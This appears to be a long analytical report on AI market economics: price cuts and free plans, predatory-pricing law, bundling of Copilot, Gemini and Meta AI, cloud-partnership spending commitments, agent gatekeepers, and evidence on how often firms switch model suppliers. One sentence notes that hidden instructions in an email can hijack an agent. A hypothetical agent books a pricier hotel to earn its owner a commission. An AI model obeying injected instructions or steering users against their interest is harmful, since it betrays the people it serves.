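India is the largest national case. From November 2025, OpenAI offered people there a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, and Google gave customers of the phone company Jio 18 free months of a more expensive plan. Few students or Indian households would have paid full price, so the companies gave up less revenue than they would appear to from the list prices.

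A free service can also pay for itself without charging its users. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then, so this was at most about $1 per user per year, too little to pay for much computing. Altman had earlier called advertising a last resort. For someone who relies on the free version, advertisements are a mild form of harvesting through quality.

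### Looking for the harvest

The price of a given level of capability has kept falling, when it should have stopped if firms had begun to exploit their customers' dependence. TSE puts the drop for models as good as GPT-4 at about 90% in 16 months. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, notes that long-distance phone calls took about 15 years to become 90% cheaper after deregulation (quoted at length in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*).

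The best models have not become more expensive either. In May 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written for Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model. Opus 5.5 now costs $4 and $20, and the more powerful Fable 5.1 costs $10 and $50. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Dina lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's growth over the same period.

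Customers' bills may still go up. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* study found that companies respond to lower prices by moving to better models, so the average price they pay per token stays fairly stable. The capability of the typical model in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on the study's scale during 2025. Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots because they read files, run tests and check their own work. A finance director whose AI bill doubles might suspect a trap, even though every listed price has fallen.

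Changes in billing are more plausible examples of firms charging customers more once they depend on a product. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its paid plans, saying that some people ran its coding tool around the clock. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, moved its Copilot coding assistant to usage-based billing in June 2026, explaining that it had been absorbing much of the cost of long agent sessions. Anthropic's self-service plan for large companies now charges a fee per seat plus metered rates for all use. By Sacra's figures, metered use already brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so flat plans were not its main source of revenue in that period.

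These changes mostly affect people who cost more to serve than they pay, so cost is enough to explain them. That doesn't rule out a plan to raise prices once customers are dependent, because a firm with such a plan would probably start with the same people. The later stage of such a plan, in which prices rise for profitable customers who have no alternative, has not appeared so far.

Office software comes closer to that description. In July 2026 Microsoft raised the monthly price of Microsoft 365 E3, a widely used business package, from $36 to $39 per user, citing added AI and security features. The 8% increase is modest, but it applies to customers whether or not they wanted the AI. Microsoft could charge it because companies had already depended on its document, email and spreadsheet software for decades before Copilot.

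### Other reasons to sell cheaply

Falling costs explain most of the decline in token prices. The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* study gives two technical causes and one commercial one: newer models need less computation to reach the same level, better hardware and software make each computation cheaper, and competition, including from open-weight models, pushes prices down. Anthropic's accounts support falling costs over a subsidy as the explanation, since the company cut its prices in the third quarter and still made an adjusted profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%.

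The student plans and the free years in India make reasonable sense as trial offers. The federal deals fit that explanation less well because they gave whole agencies access for a year or more, long enough to rebuild their procedures around a product. A trial that long creates switching costs, whether or not the supplier intended them.

OpenAI's losses look most like a bet by investors on growth. Its adjusted operating margin improved from -150% to -109% in one quarter while it was cutting prices, so it can get closer to profit by selling more and running its models more efficiently. Investors could find that attractive without believing that customers will be unable to leave easily, though some may believe it.

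The bet could still lead companies to exploit dependent customers, even if nobody planned it. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Tully calculates that it cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its first filing. If demand grew more slowly than the company expects, it would need another way to cover these commitments, and the obvious one would be to raise prices for customers who could not easily leave. OpenAI would face the same temptation. In one respect, this possibility is more worrying than Horder's version, because it requires no bad intentions at the start.

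### The legal test for predatory pricing

American law has a demanding test for selling cheaply in order to harm competition. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court required proof that the seller's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that it had a realistic chance of earning the loss back through higher prices. Courts usually compare prices with the costs that rise with each sale. Training a model is a fixed cost, so most of OpenAI's loss would not count.

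According to public figures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells below cost overall. The $1 federal deals and free student plans are below cost if a court considers them separately from the rest of the business. Even then, the second condition, recovering the losses, is very hard to meet. A supplier would have to charge more than the competitive price for years while competing with dozens of developers and open-weight models. Contracts don't bind many customers either. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than its sales in the previous three months.

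The case for a deliberate strategy is weaker because so many firms are cutting prices at the same time. Each would have to bear its own losses and then share the later gains with the others. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court thought it implausible that Japanese television makers had conspired for about two decades to lose money in the hope of a monopoly they had still not gained.

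European law is easier to break. Since *AKZO* (1991), a dominant firm can act illegally even when its prices cover the costs that rise with each sale, if those prices are below its average total cost and part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The EU's top court decided in *Tetra Pak II* (1996) that regulators do not have to prove that the firm could recover its losses. OpenAI is at greater risk under these rules, since its total costs in 2025 were $34 billion against revenue of $13 billion, and ChatGPT's 60% share of the chatbot market in 2024 was above the 50% at which European courts normally presume dominance. OpenAI could reply that research on future models is not a cost of providing its current service. A regulator would also need evidence of a plan to eliminate a rival, and the published parts of OpenAI's strategy documents show only that it wants to beat competitors and keep customers.

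Both tests are hard to apply to the companies best able to afford years of losses. Alphabet and Microsoft report the cost of running Gemini and Copilot only as part of much larger businesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether profits from search advertising and office software are subsidizing cheap AI.

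## Bundling, default settings and cloud contracts

Microsoft and Google can also use their older products to put AI in front of people who never asked for it. They can add an assistant to an email program, for example, or make it open when someone presses a button on a phone. Some of these practices only make people use AI more, while others make it hard to stop, though critics tend to call them all lock-in. A large button for an assistant doesn't create lock-in because people can ignore it, although it may be how they came to use the assistant. Stored preferences do create lock-in if people can't transfer them to a rival, because switching could mean losing three years of them.

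### AI features that are hard to refuse

In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) analyse 90 examples of how 53 apps pushed AI on their users. The three researchers, based in France, gathered the examples over four months, starting in September 2024, from their own use, people they knew and an appeal on social media. They included only apps that had previously worked without generative AI. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared the results with an existing catalogue of deceptive design patterns, which are interfaces that steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make.

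Many apps gave AI the best space on the screen. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, in the menu bar and whenever someone selected text. In the note-taking app Notion, users could accidentally open the AI assistant by pressing the space bar, while they had to type a slash for other commands.

Some features were also hard to refuse. Snapchat kept its assistant above all other conversations, and users could not remove it. The sports app Strava added AI comments to workouts with no way to turn them off. Google Play let people turn off an AI feature only temporarily. X, formerly Twitter, made users complete five steps to stop it from training AI on their data.

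Beignon and colleagues give no percentages because their sample reflects the apps they happen to use. They do not claim that the designers meant harm. They also did not measure whether companies promote AI more aggressively than they promoted earlier features, so the study documents the practice without showing how unusual it is.

Nearly all of these designs increase use without making it hard to leave. A user annoyed by Snapchat's assistant, for example, can keep ignoring it. The sample also includes Notion, Strava and the French search engine Qwant, which, unlike Google and Microsoft, don't rent out computing power on a large scale and so would gain little from an economy that depends on AI in general. They probably added AI because they feared looking out of date, which fits the competitive-pressure reading.

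### Copilot and the hidden cheaper plan

On October 31, 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the home versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. The ACCC, the country's competition and consumer regulator, took the company to court a year later, as its *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365* explains.

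The ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, without mentioning the "Classic" plan, which kept the old features at the old price. Subscribers learned of this plan only if they clicked "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The regulator accuses Microsoft of deliberately hiding the plan to keep more people on the more expensive plans. If every affected subscriber renewed once at the higher price, Microsoft collected an extra A$108 million to A$135 million, though many might have chosen Copilot anyway.

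Microsoft had told customers that the price increase reflected a decade of improvements and would pay for new ones. In November 2025 it apologised and offered refunds to subscribers who moved to the Classic plan. Australia's Federal Court has yet to decide whether Microsoft broke the law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation in July 2026.

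The alleged conduct is good evidence that Microsoft wanted people to pay for AI they had not chosen. It is weaker evidence that Copilot made them dependent, because Microsoft raised the price when it added Copilot, before subscribers had built any of their work around it. Subscribers stayed because they already depended on Word, Excel and the rest of the package, for which the ACCC saw few substitutes, and this dependence helped Microsoft spread Copilot.

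The UK's other Microsoft case concerns business customers and comes closer to being about lock-in. In May 2026 the CMA began investigating the company's business software, which has more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. On October 16 it proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator set special rules for the company. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, reported that the regulator cited barriers to switching and was also looking at bundling and Copilot's rivals. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027 for the final ruling.

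An anonymous provider of AI services told the regulator that customers should not have to adopt Microsoft's AI "in order to obtain effective access to their own work context". If a company has ten years of emails and documents in Microsoft's systems and a rival assistant can search only half of them, replacing Copilot means accepting a worse assistant or moving the whole archive elsewhere. Changing the assistant is then nearly as hard as changing the office software. This would be lock-in, but the complaint comes from a competitor that would benefit from easier access, and the regulator has not made its final decision.

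### Gemini on phones and in offices

Google has put its Gemini models into several products, including Search, which since May 2024 has shown AI-written answers called AI Overviews above many results. This gives AI a huge audience, but people can still use another search engine.

In January 2025 Google also included Gemini in its business Workspace plans, which cover email, documents and meetings. A customer on the Business Standard plan had paid $12 a month per person, plus $20 for each person who wanted Gemini. The new price was $14 with Gemini included. A company of 100 people that had bought Gemini for 10 of them paid $1,400 a month both before and after the change. A company of the same size that had bought it for more people saved money, and one that had not bought it paid $200 a month more.

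The bundle also put rivals at a disadvantage from the first day. Before it, a company could buy a competing assistant for $20 instead of Gemini and spend the same amount. Afterwards, the competing assistant cost an extra $20, because the company was already paying for Gemini. This is foreclosure, which makes it harder for rivals to reach customers. It need not create any switching cost, because an employee who dislikes Gemini can still stop using it at any time.

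On phones, Google has paid for the default position. Beignon and colleagues note that a long press of the power button on Samsung's Galaxy S25 opens Gemini, and a Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company paid Samsung to install it. Changing the default takes a minute or two, but Google would have little reason to pay if most people did. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the government's search case, barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini but let it keep paying for placement. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In the UK, Google already has strategic market status in search and mobile, according to The Next Web's *The CMA opens its fourth Strategic Market Status case into Microsoft*.

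### Meta's assistant and the ban on rivals

Meta added its assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. The search bar that people used to find contacts and old messages now also led to Meta AI. In July the Italian competition authority opened a case, alleging that Meta had used its strength in messaging to impose the assistant on people who had not asked for it.

Three months later Meta changed its terms for businesses so that general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT, would have to leave WhatsApp by January 15, 2026. In December the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban during the investigation, and the European Commission opened its own case. Claw Times, summarising another site's article, reports that the Commission also imposed interim measures. Meta argued that chatbots strained a system built for businesses to talk to their customers, and that people could easily reach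 rival assistants elsewhere.

The search bar only raised use, but the ban removed an option that people already had. A WhatsApp user who preferred ChatGPT would have had to leave the app to reach it, and leaving WhatsApp for good is hard when friends and family stay. Meta imposed the ban after people had come to rely on WhatsApp, which makes it stronger evidence of deliberate design than anything Google or Microsoft did in these cases. However, the ban shows that Meta wanted to keep rivals out of WhatsApp, and is weak evidence of how fast Meta builds AI. Claw Times also points out that a platform that had never admitted rivals could have achieved the same result without attracting a case.

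### Is integration the product?

The firms have a serious answer to these criticisms. An assistant needs access to a calendar to arrange a meeting, and to a spreadsheet to explain the figures in it. Copying everything into a separate chatbot is slow and may be less secure. Even *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), which argues that agents should be independent of the big platforms, accepts that users may benefit from the convenience of an assistant in products they already know.

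This explains why Microsoft would connect Copilot to Word, but not why it would leave the cheaper plan out of its emails. Nor does it by itself justify refusing a rival the same connection when the customer has agreed to it. Security is a better reason for refusing, since hidden instructions in an email can hijack an agent, and Claw Times mentions 341 malicious add-ons on ClawHub designed to steal users' data. A platform owner could still admit rivals that pass a security check. If it applied the same check to its own assistant, the view that dependence is a by-product would be more convincing, because customers would be staying for the connection itself.

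### How cloud contracts bind AI developers

AI developers can be locked in as well. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is based on what they submitted up to September 2024 and on public sources up to January 2025. The agency's technology staff wrote the report and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners supported it only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

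In each partnership the cloud provider invested in the developer, and the developer promised to spend much of the money on that provider's cloud. The staff call this "circular spending". The publicly reported amounts were:

| Partnership | Investment | Promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, before any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
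| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised Google more than Google had invested in it. One cloud provider, whose name the agency blacked out, listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. A provider noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, since it could resell the capacity or use it internally.

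Such a promise can make leaving pointless. Suppose a developer must pay a cloud provider $4 billion over five years, whether or not it uses the machines. After two years it still owes $2.4 billion. If a rival then offers the same computing for $1.8 billion, moving would raise the developer's remaining bill to $4.2 billion. Even if the rival charged nothing, the developer would save nothing by moving. The rival can compete only for computing the developer needs beyond what it has promised to buy.

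Other terms affected how developers could sell. At least one contract effectively stopped a developer from releasing a model on its own service earlier, or in a substantially better version, than on its partner's cloud. This gave customers less reason to buy from the developer directly. In several partnerships, cloud providers also received a share of revenue, so they could profit even from some of the developers' direct sales.

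The partnerships also gave cloud providers detailed information about companies they might later compete with. According to the FTC, one provider saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. The developers got a lot in return, including discounted computing when it was scarce, engineering help and access to business customers. They may also have had few other sources of computing. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not commit to long contracts.

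The exclusive terms have since loosened. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in January 2025 and lost its first claim on new capacity nine months later. In return, it kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though those rights are no longer exclusive. In November 2025, Anthropic added Microsoft as its third large cloud provider and promised to buy $30 billion of computing from it. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

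But the spending commitments have grown much larger. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Microsoft's cloud is more than 18 times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI by the time of the FTC report, and Anthropic's total commitments are even larger. Each developer can now have several cloud providers compete for its business when it needs more capacity, but it cannot easily get out of the commitments it has already made.

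An AI developer that has promised to pay a cloud provider a fixed sum for computing loses money while the machines are idle, so it has a reason to sign up customers quickly even if it has no plan to make it hard for them to leave. The cloud provider gets paid whether or not those customers stay with the developer.

In March 2026 Amazon and Microsoft announced changes to give British cloud customers more choice, but the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) found that more could be done.

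### Agents as a new gateway

Personal AI agents could keep users both because they are the default and because they are hard to leave. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released agents that can act for ordinary consumers. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, summarises "New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers", a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Colville expects the companies to try to become intermediaries for almost everything people do online, including shopping, travel, news and public services.

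A company in that position could charge sellers for access to customers, favour those that pay and use what it knows about each person to set prices. Suppose an agent can book one of two equally good hotel rooms. The first costs $100 and earns the agent's owner a 5% commission, or $5. The second costs $104 and earns a 20% commission, or $20.80. Booking the second room earns the owner $15.80 more and costs the traveller $4 more. The traveller may never see the cheaper room, which makes this way of profiting from worse service hard to notice.

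The largest technology firms have an advantage in AI assistants because they already own many of the products around them. Colville lists 29 such products for Google and 18 for Microsoft, and separates those that steer people towards the firm's own services from those that share data or have private connections with the assistant. Steering increases use, while private connections can make an assistant harder to leave, because a rival agent that cannot read someone's messages, calendar and past purchases will do a worse job. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* adds that platform companies can train agents on their users' working habits, and can buy or obstruct new competitors.

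Owning a major phone system or office suite has not been enough to win the market for AI agents so far. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together account for 84% of AI agents. Of the three, only Google owns such a platform. The article covers an advisory opinion by the French competition authority, which warns that the market could narrow from competing chatbots into a gateway but accuses no company of breaking the law. A white paper from ICLE, a law and economics research centre, stresses that rivalry is intense and increasingly depends on distribution. If so, the platform owners' advantage may grow as agents spread to people who use whatever is already on their phones.

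Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that agents must either serve their users or disclose when they are serving a company. The danger to the traveller also depends on how easily she can leave. If her agent makes 50 bookings a year like the one above, it overcharges her by $200. If she can move her preferences, permissions and payment details to a competitor in a few minutes, she has good reason to leave once she notices. If setting up a new agent would take $300 worth of her time, she may put up with the overcharging for another year, and by then the agent will have even more information about her.

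## How dependent customers are and how often they switch

Customers are more dependent on AI suppliers the more work they have handed to AI, the more they would lose without it and the less readily they change supplier. Contracts and default settings show what suppliers have tried to do, but they don't measure this dependence.

### How many businesses use AI, and for what

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten, mainly because researchers count different things. The US Census Bureau surveys a national sample in which each business counts equally, whatever its size, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tracks the latest results. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero,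 Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the American figure from the same research.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two commercial sources. Ramp, a payments company, checks which businesses in its data paid for an AI product in a given month. McKinsey, a consultancy, surveys individuals, 36% of whom work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

| Who measured it | What counts as use | Share using AI |
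|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September to October 2026 | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% of US businesses |
| Ramp, September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9% of US businesses in its data |
| Yotzov and colleagues, published February 2026 | Executives report that the firm uses AI | 69% of firms in four countries |
| Barrero and colleagues, from the same research | Executives report that the firm uses AI | 78% of US firms |
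| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Respondents report regular use in at least one function | Nearly nine in ten organisations |

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. This figure appears to come from Ramp's data. If so, it describes Ramp's customers, not the whole economy.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the Census figures published in October. On average over six surveys, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on an extra set of Census questions, found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 employed 32% of workers.

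Using AI at all is a weak sign of dependence, since a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot could easily stop. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). About 10% of businesses reported such use in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The share rose to about 18% that November, when the bureau began asking about use in any business function.

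The stricter series ends there because the new wording replaced the old. It had grown by 68% in a year, by the Federal Reserve (2026) count. If use in production has since grown as fast as use in general, about 14% of businesses would have been using AI in production by October 2026.

Most of this use looked shallow at the start of the year. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

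The critics' argument depends heavily on firms letting staff go. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok notes that only 2.0% reported a decrease and 2.3% an increase, while 95.7% reported no change. At that point, most firms probably still employed people who could manage without AI, although a firm can also lose a skill when the people who have it move to other work. AI use has grown by about two-fifths since November 2025, so this may be less true now.

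### What happens when the service stops

None of these figures measures what a business would lose if its AI stopped working. An outage does, at least for a few hours.

Suppose a customer service desk receives 600 queries an hour. AI answers 500 and staff answer 100, though staff could answer 200 in an emergency. If the AI supplier fails for three hours, 1,200 queries go unanswered. If the desk can switch to another supplier in ten minutes, the backlog is about 67. The difference between the two backlogs measures the desk's dependence on one supplier. If both suppliers run on the same cloud and it fails for three hours, the backlog is 1,200 even with a second supplier, and that figure measures the desk's dependence on AI.

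A study of a real outage would therefore need to record how much work customers lost and whether they had a second supplier ready. It would still reveal little about how long customers would take to recover if the service never came back. The desk would then have to hire and train people to answer 400 more queries an hour, which might take months. A longer interruption, such as the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026, is a better test of recovery time.

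Experiments that give AI to some workers and not others offer an indirect estimate of how much customers depend on it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) cites field experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and elsewhere. Those with an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks on average. If losing the assistant reversed that gain, a team's output would fall from 126 tasks to 100, or by about a fifth. That would hurt, but most companies would survive it, provided their developers still remembered how to work without it. A team that has handed whole projects to AI agents would find it harder to carry on without them.

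### Leaders that last a few months

Records of actual use are a better guide to switching than surveys. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines two sets of these records. It is the longer working paper behind the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* study of falling prices. Two of its four authors work for Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon.

The first data set consists of public usage figures for 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one account. The second comes from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and records which models each business customer used each day from July 2023 to June 2025.

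On OpenRouter, the most popular model usually stayed on top for only a few months. The ten leading models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, yet none of them had existed in February. Among developers, Anthropic reached 50% of use early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took a large share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. The number of developers on the platform nearly doubled over the year, from 43 to 85, almost entirely because of newcomers with open-weight models.

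However, much of this turnover was between models from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of rival models barely changed.

By contrast, when rivals launched Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's coding model, both grew fast without an immediate drop in the use of other companies' models. The newcomers seem to have picked up new work while established suppliers kept what they had, much as Farrell and Shapiro's model of markets with switching costs predicts. Demirer and colleagues could see only each model's total use in the weeks around a launch, so they may have missed customers switching in both directions.

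In the Azure records, which follow individual companies, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later. But most of those companies still used one model for over 90% of their work, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the companies were trying out the others. Azure offered few popular models besides OpenAI's at the time, so a company that used two models may well have had only one supplier.

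A company that uses one model heavily is not necessarily locked in. It may be able to switch easily, and monthly shares don't show how many companies can.

### How strongly price moves customers

Demirer and colleagues also estimated how customers respond to price, but could do so only for open-weight models, which many companies host and sell at different prices. When a host raised its price by 1%, its usage fell by about 1.1%.

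That is a weak response, given that the hosts sell the same model. A host that raised its price by 10% would keep about 90% of its usage and nearly all its revenue. Speed and reliability vary between hosts, which may explain some of the loyalty. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, so part of the response is automatic. The estimate covers moves between hosts, not moves between models such as Claude and Gemini.

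The AI Now Institute argues that cloud firms gain even when AI gets cheaper. For that to happen, a price cut must raise total use proportionally more than the price falls. Demand for AI as a whole responds less to price than demand for a single host does, because customers can leave a host without giving up AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that cheaper AI raises total spending in the short run, though they think it could over several years as firms find new uses.

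### Why OpenRouter understates lock-in

OpenRouter makes it unusually easy to switch models. Users can send their next request to a different model, pay from the same credit and name a backup in case the first model fails. A company that buys directly from an AI developer has to connect its systems to a new supplier, negotiate a contract and get its security staff's approval before it can switch. It may also have promised to spend a minimum amount, as Anthropic has been asking its large customers to do.

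The users are also unusual. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, point out that people who join such a marketplace already wanted to compare models. Many are young technology firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. Nagle and Yue estimate that the platform carried just under 1% of the market for metered AI use, which excludes subscriptions to products such as ChatGPT.

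For these reasons, the OpenRouter data is stronger evidence about other customers when it shows people staying than when it shows them switching. If OpenRouter customers stay despite a better offer, a bank with a three-year contract is even more likely to stay, but the bank may be stuck even if they switch often.

### Cheap models that few people used

In 2025 many OpenRouter customers did stay put. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same score on standard tests. Yet open-weight models had only about a quarter of use in both January and December. (The paper is inconsistent about the months between. Its introduction puts the share below 30% throughout, while a later section has it reaching 45% in August.)

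Nagle and Yue studied the same marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of use and over 95% of revenue, and cost roughly six times as much as open-weight models. Quality explains only part of the gap. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science. In the first half of 2025, they took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

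For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue matched closed models with open-weight ones that were both cheaper and better on a given test. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for instance, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two tests and cost $0.18 per million tokens instead of $2.00. They estimated that if all users of the closed models had switched to these alternatives, average prices would have fallen by about 71% and test scores would have risen by 14%.

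They applied that saving to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025 by extrapolating from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. This gave $24.8 billion in forgone savings, with a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion under other assumptions.

The $24.8 billion estimate does not measure the cost of lock-in. It extrapolates from data on about 1% of the market to the rest. It also counts spending as waste when customers are paying for something they value but the tests do not measure, such as reliability or a supplier they can sue. Part of the saving also does not depend on open-weight models, since some customers could have moved to a newer and cheaper closed model from the same supplier.

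### Switching costs, brand or poor information

Nagle and Yue suggest several explanations, including switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information, but could not separate them, though later evidence helps a little.

Switching costs are low on OpenRouter, but not zero. A company may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model. Suppose redoing that work would cost $30,000 in engineers' time, and an open-weight model would cut the company's bill by 84%. A company that spends $10,000 a month would recover the expense in less than four months. One that spends $500 a month would need about six years, by which time the model will be obsolete. Switching costs can therefore explain why small customers stay, but large customers account for most of the spending.

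*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis from New York University, provides a further test of whether adjusting instructions is the main obstacle to switching. When one group of closed models became 10% more expensive, use of a typical closed rival rose by about 1.3%, while use of a typical open-weight rival rose by less than 0.1%. The same split appeared when an open-weight group became more expensive. If adjusting instructions were the main obstacle, moving from OpenAI to Google should be about as hard as moving from OpenAI to DeepSeek, so customers seem to have had some objection to open-weight models in particular. The comparison is imperfect because some of the moves between closed models may have been between two products of the same developer.

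Brand may discourage customers from switching away from the leading AI developers. Nagle and Yue cite the old saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and think managers now feel the same about these developers. But loyalty to any one of them looks weak, given how quickly Anthropic, Google and xAI replaced one another at the top.

Poor information is a less obvious explanation for customers' choices on OpenRouter, which publishes prices and rankings. Still, Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on their own computers could send information back to China. These mistakes should become less common as more companies try the models.

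Usage on OpenRouter did change in 2026. In July, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity there, according to Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 journal version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and still finds open-weight models about 90% cheaper, but the usage figures quoted from it in *LLMs werden radikal billiger* stop at the end of 2025.

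Closed models' falling share of use on OpenRouter does not necessarily mean that customers left them, because total use may have grown. Lisk recorded a threefold rise in weekly use of OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. If use also tripled from December to July, every 100 units in December would have become 300 by July. Closed models' use would have risen from 75 units to about 100, even as their share fell from 75% to about a third. If the ratio of closed to open prices stayed at its 2025 level, closed models would still account for about three-quarters of spending.

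The shift is good evidence that suppliers have to compete for new work, and that buyers don't avoid cheap models for long because of brand or because they don't know about them. It is weaker evidence that existing customers leave their suppliers.

### Three suppliers on the books

Large companies increasingly use several AI suppliers. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports that 81% now use at least three model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Wang, Kahl and Xu work for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI. For the report, an outside company surveyed 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest corporations. It did not choose the executives at random, and it included only companies already using AI.

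The 81% also includes models that a company was only testing. Anthropic's models, for example, were in use at 63% of the companies if testing counts, but at 44% if only finished systems do. A company that used OpenAI in its call centre and was only testing two other models would count towards the 81%, even though losing OpenAI would disrupt its call centre.

Even so, testing a rival makes leaving easier. The customer has already signed a contract with the rival, put it through security checks and learned roughly how its model behaves. It can also use the rival's price when negotiating with its current supplier. Companies in the survey had largely moved from retraining models on their own data to writing instructions and sending different tasks to different models, which should make each model easier to replace.

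Wang and colleagues nevertheless think that switching costs are rising. Many OpenAI customers still ran older models that they had adopted early and that worked well enough. 65% of the companies preferred to buy AI from an existing supplier when they could, citing trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with existing systems. Microsoft's Copilot was the most widely used workplace chat assistant. The preference for existing suppliers fits the by-product reading, although Copilot may fit customers' systems better partly because Microsoft controls access to their documents.

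### When agents write the software

AI agents may create a deeper kind of dependence, which Schieferdecker calls "software production lock-in". An insurer whose claims-handling program runs only on Microsoft's platform has system lock-in. If the program also sits on servers that the insurer cannot easily leave, it has infrastructure lock-in. If agents from one AI developer write, test and repair the program, the insurer builds up instructions, stored knowledge and tests designed for those agents over time, and its staff learn to supervise them. The insurer may still own all the code, but if it changes supplier, it loses the means of changing that program and every other program it has.

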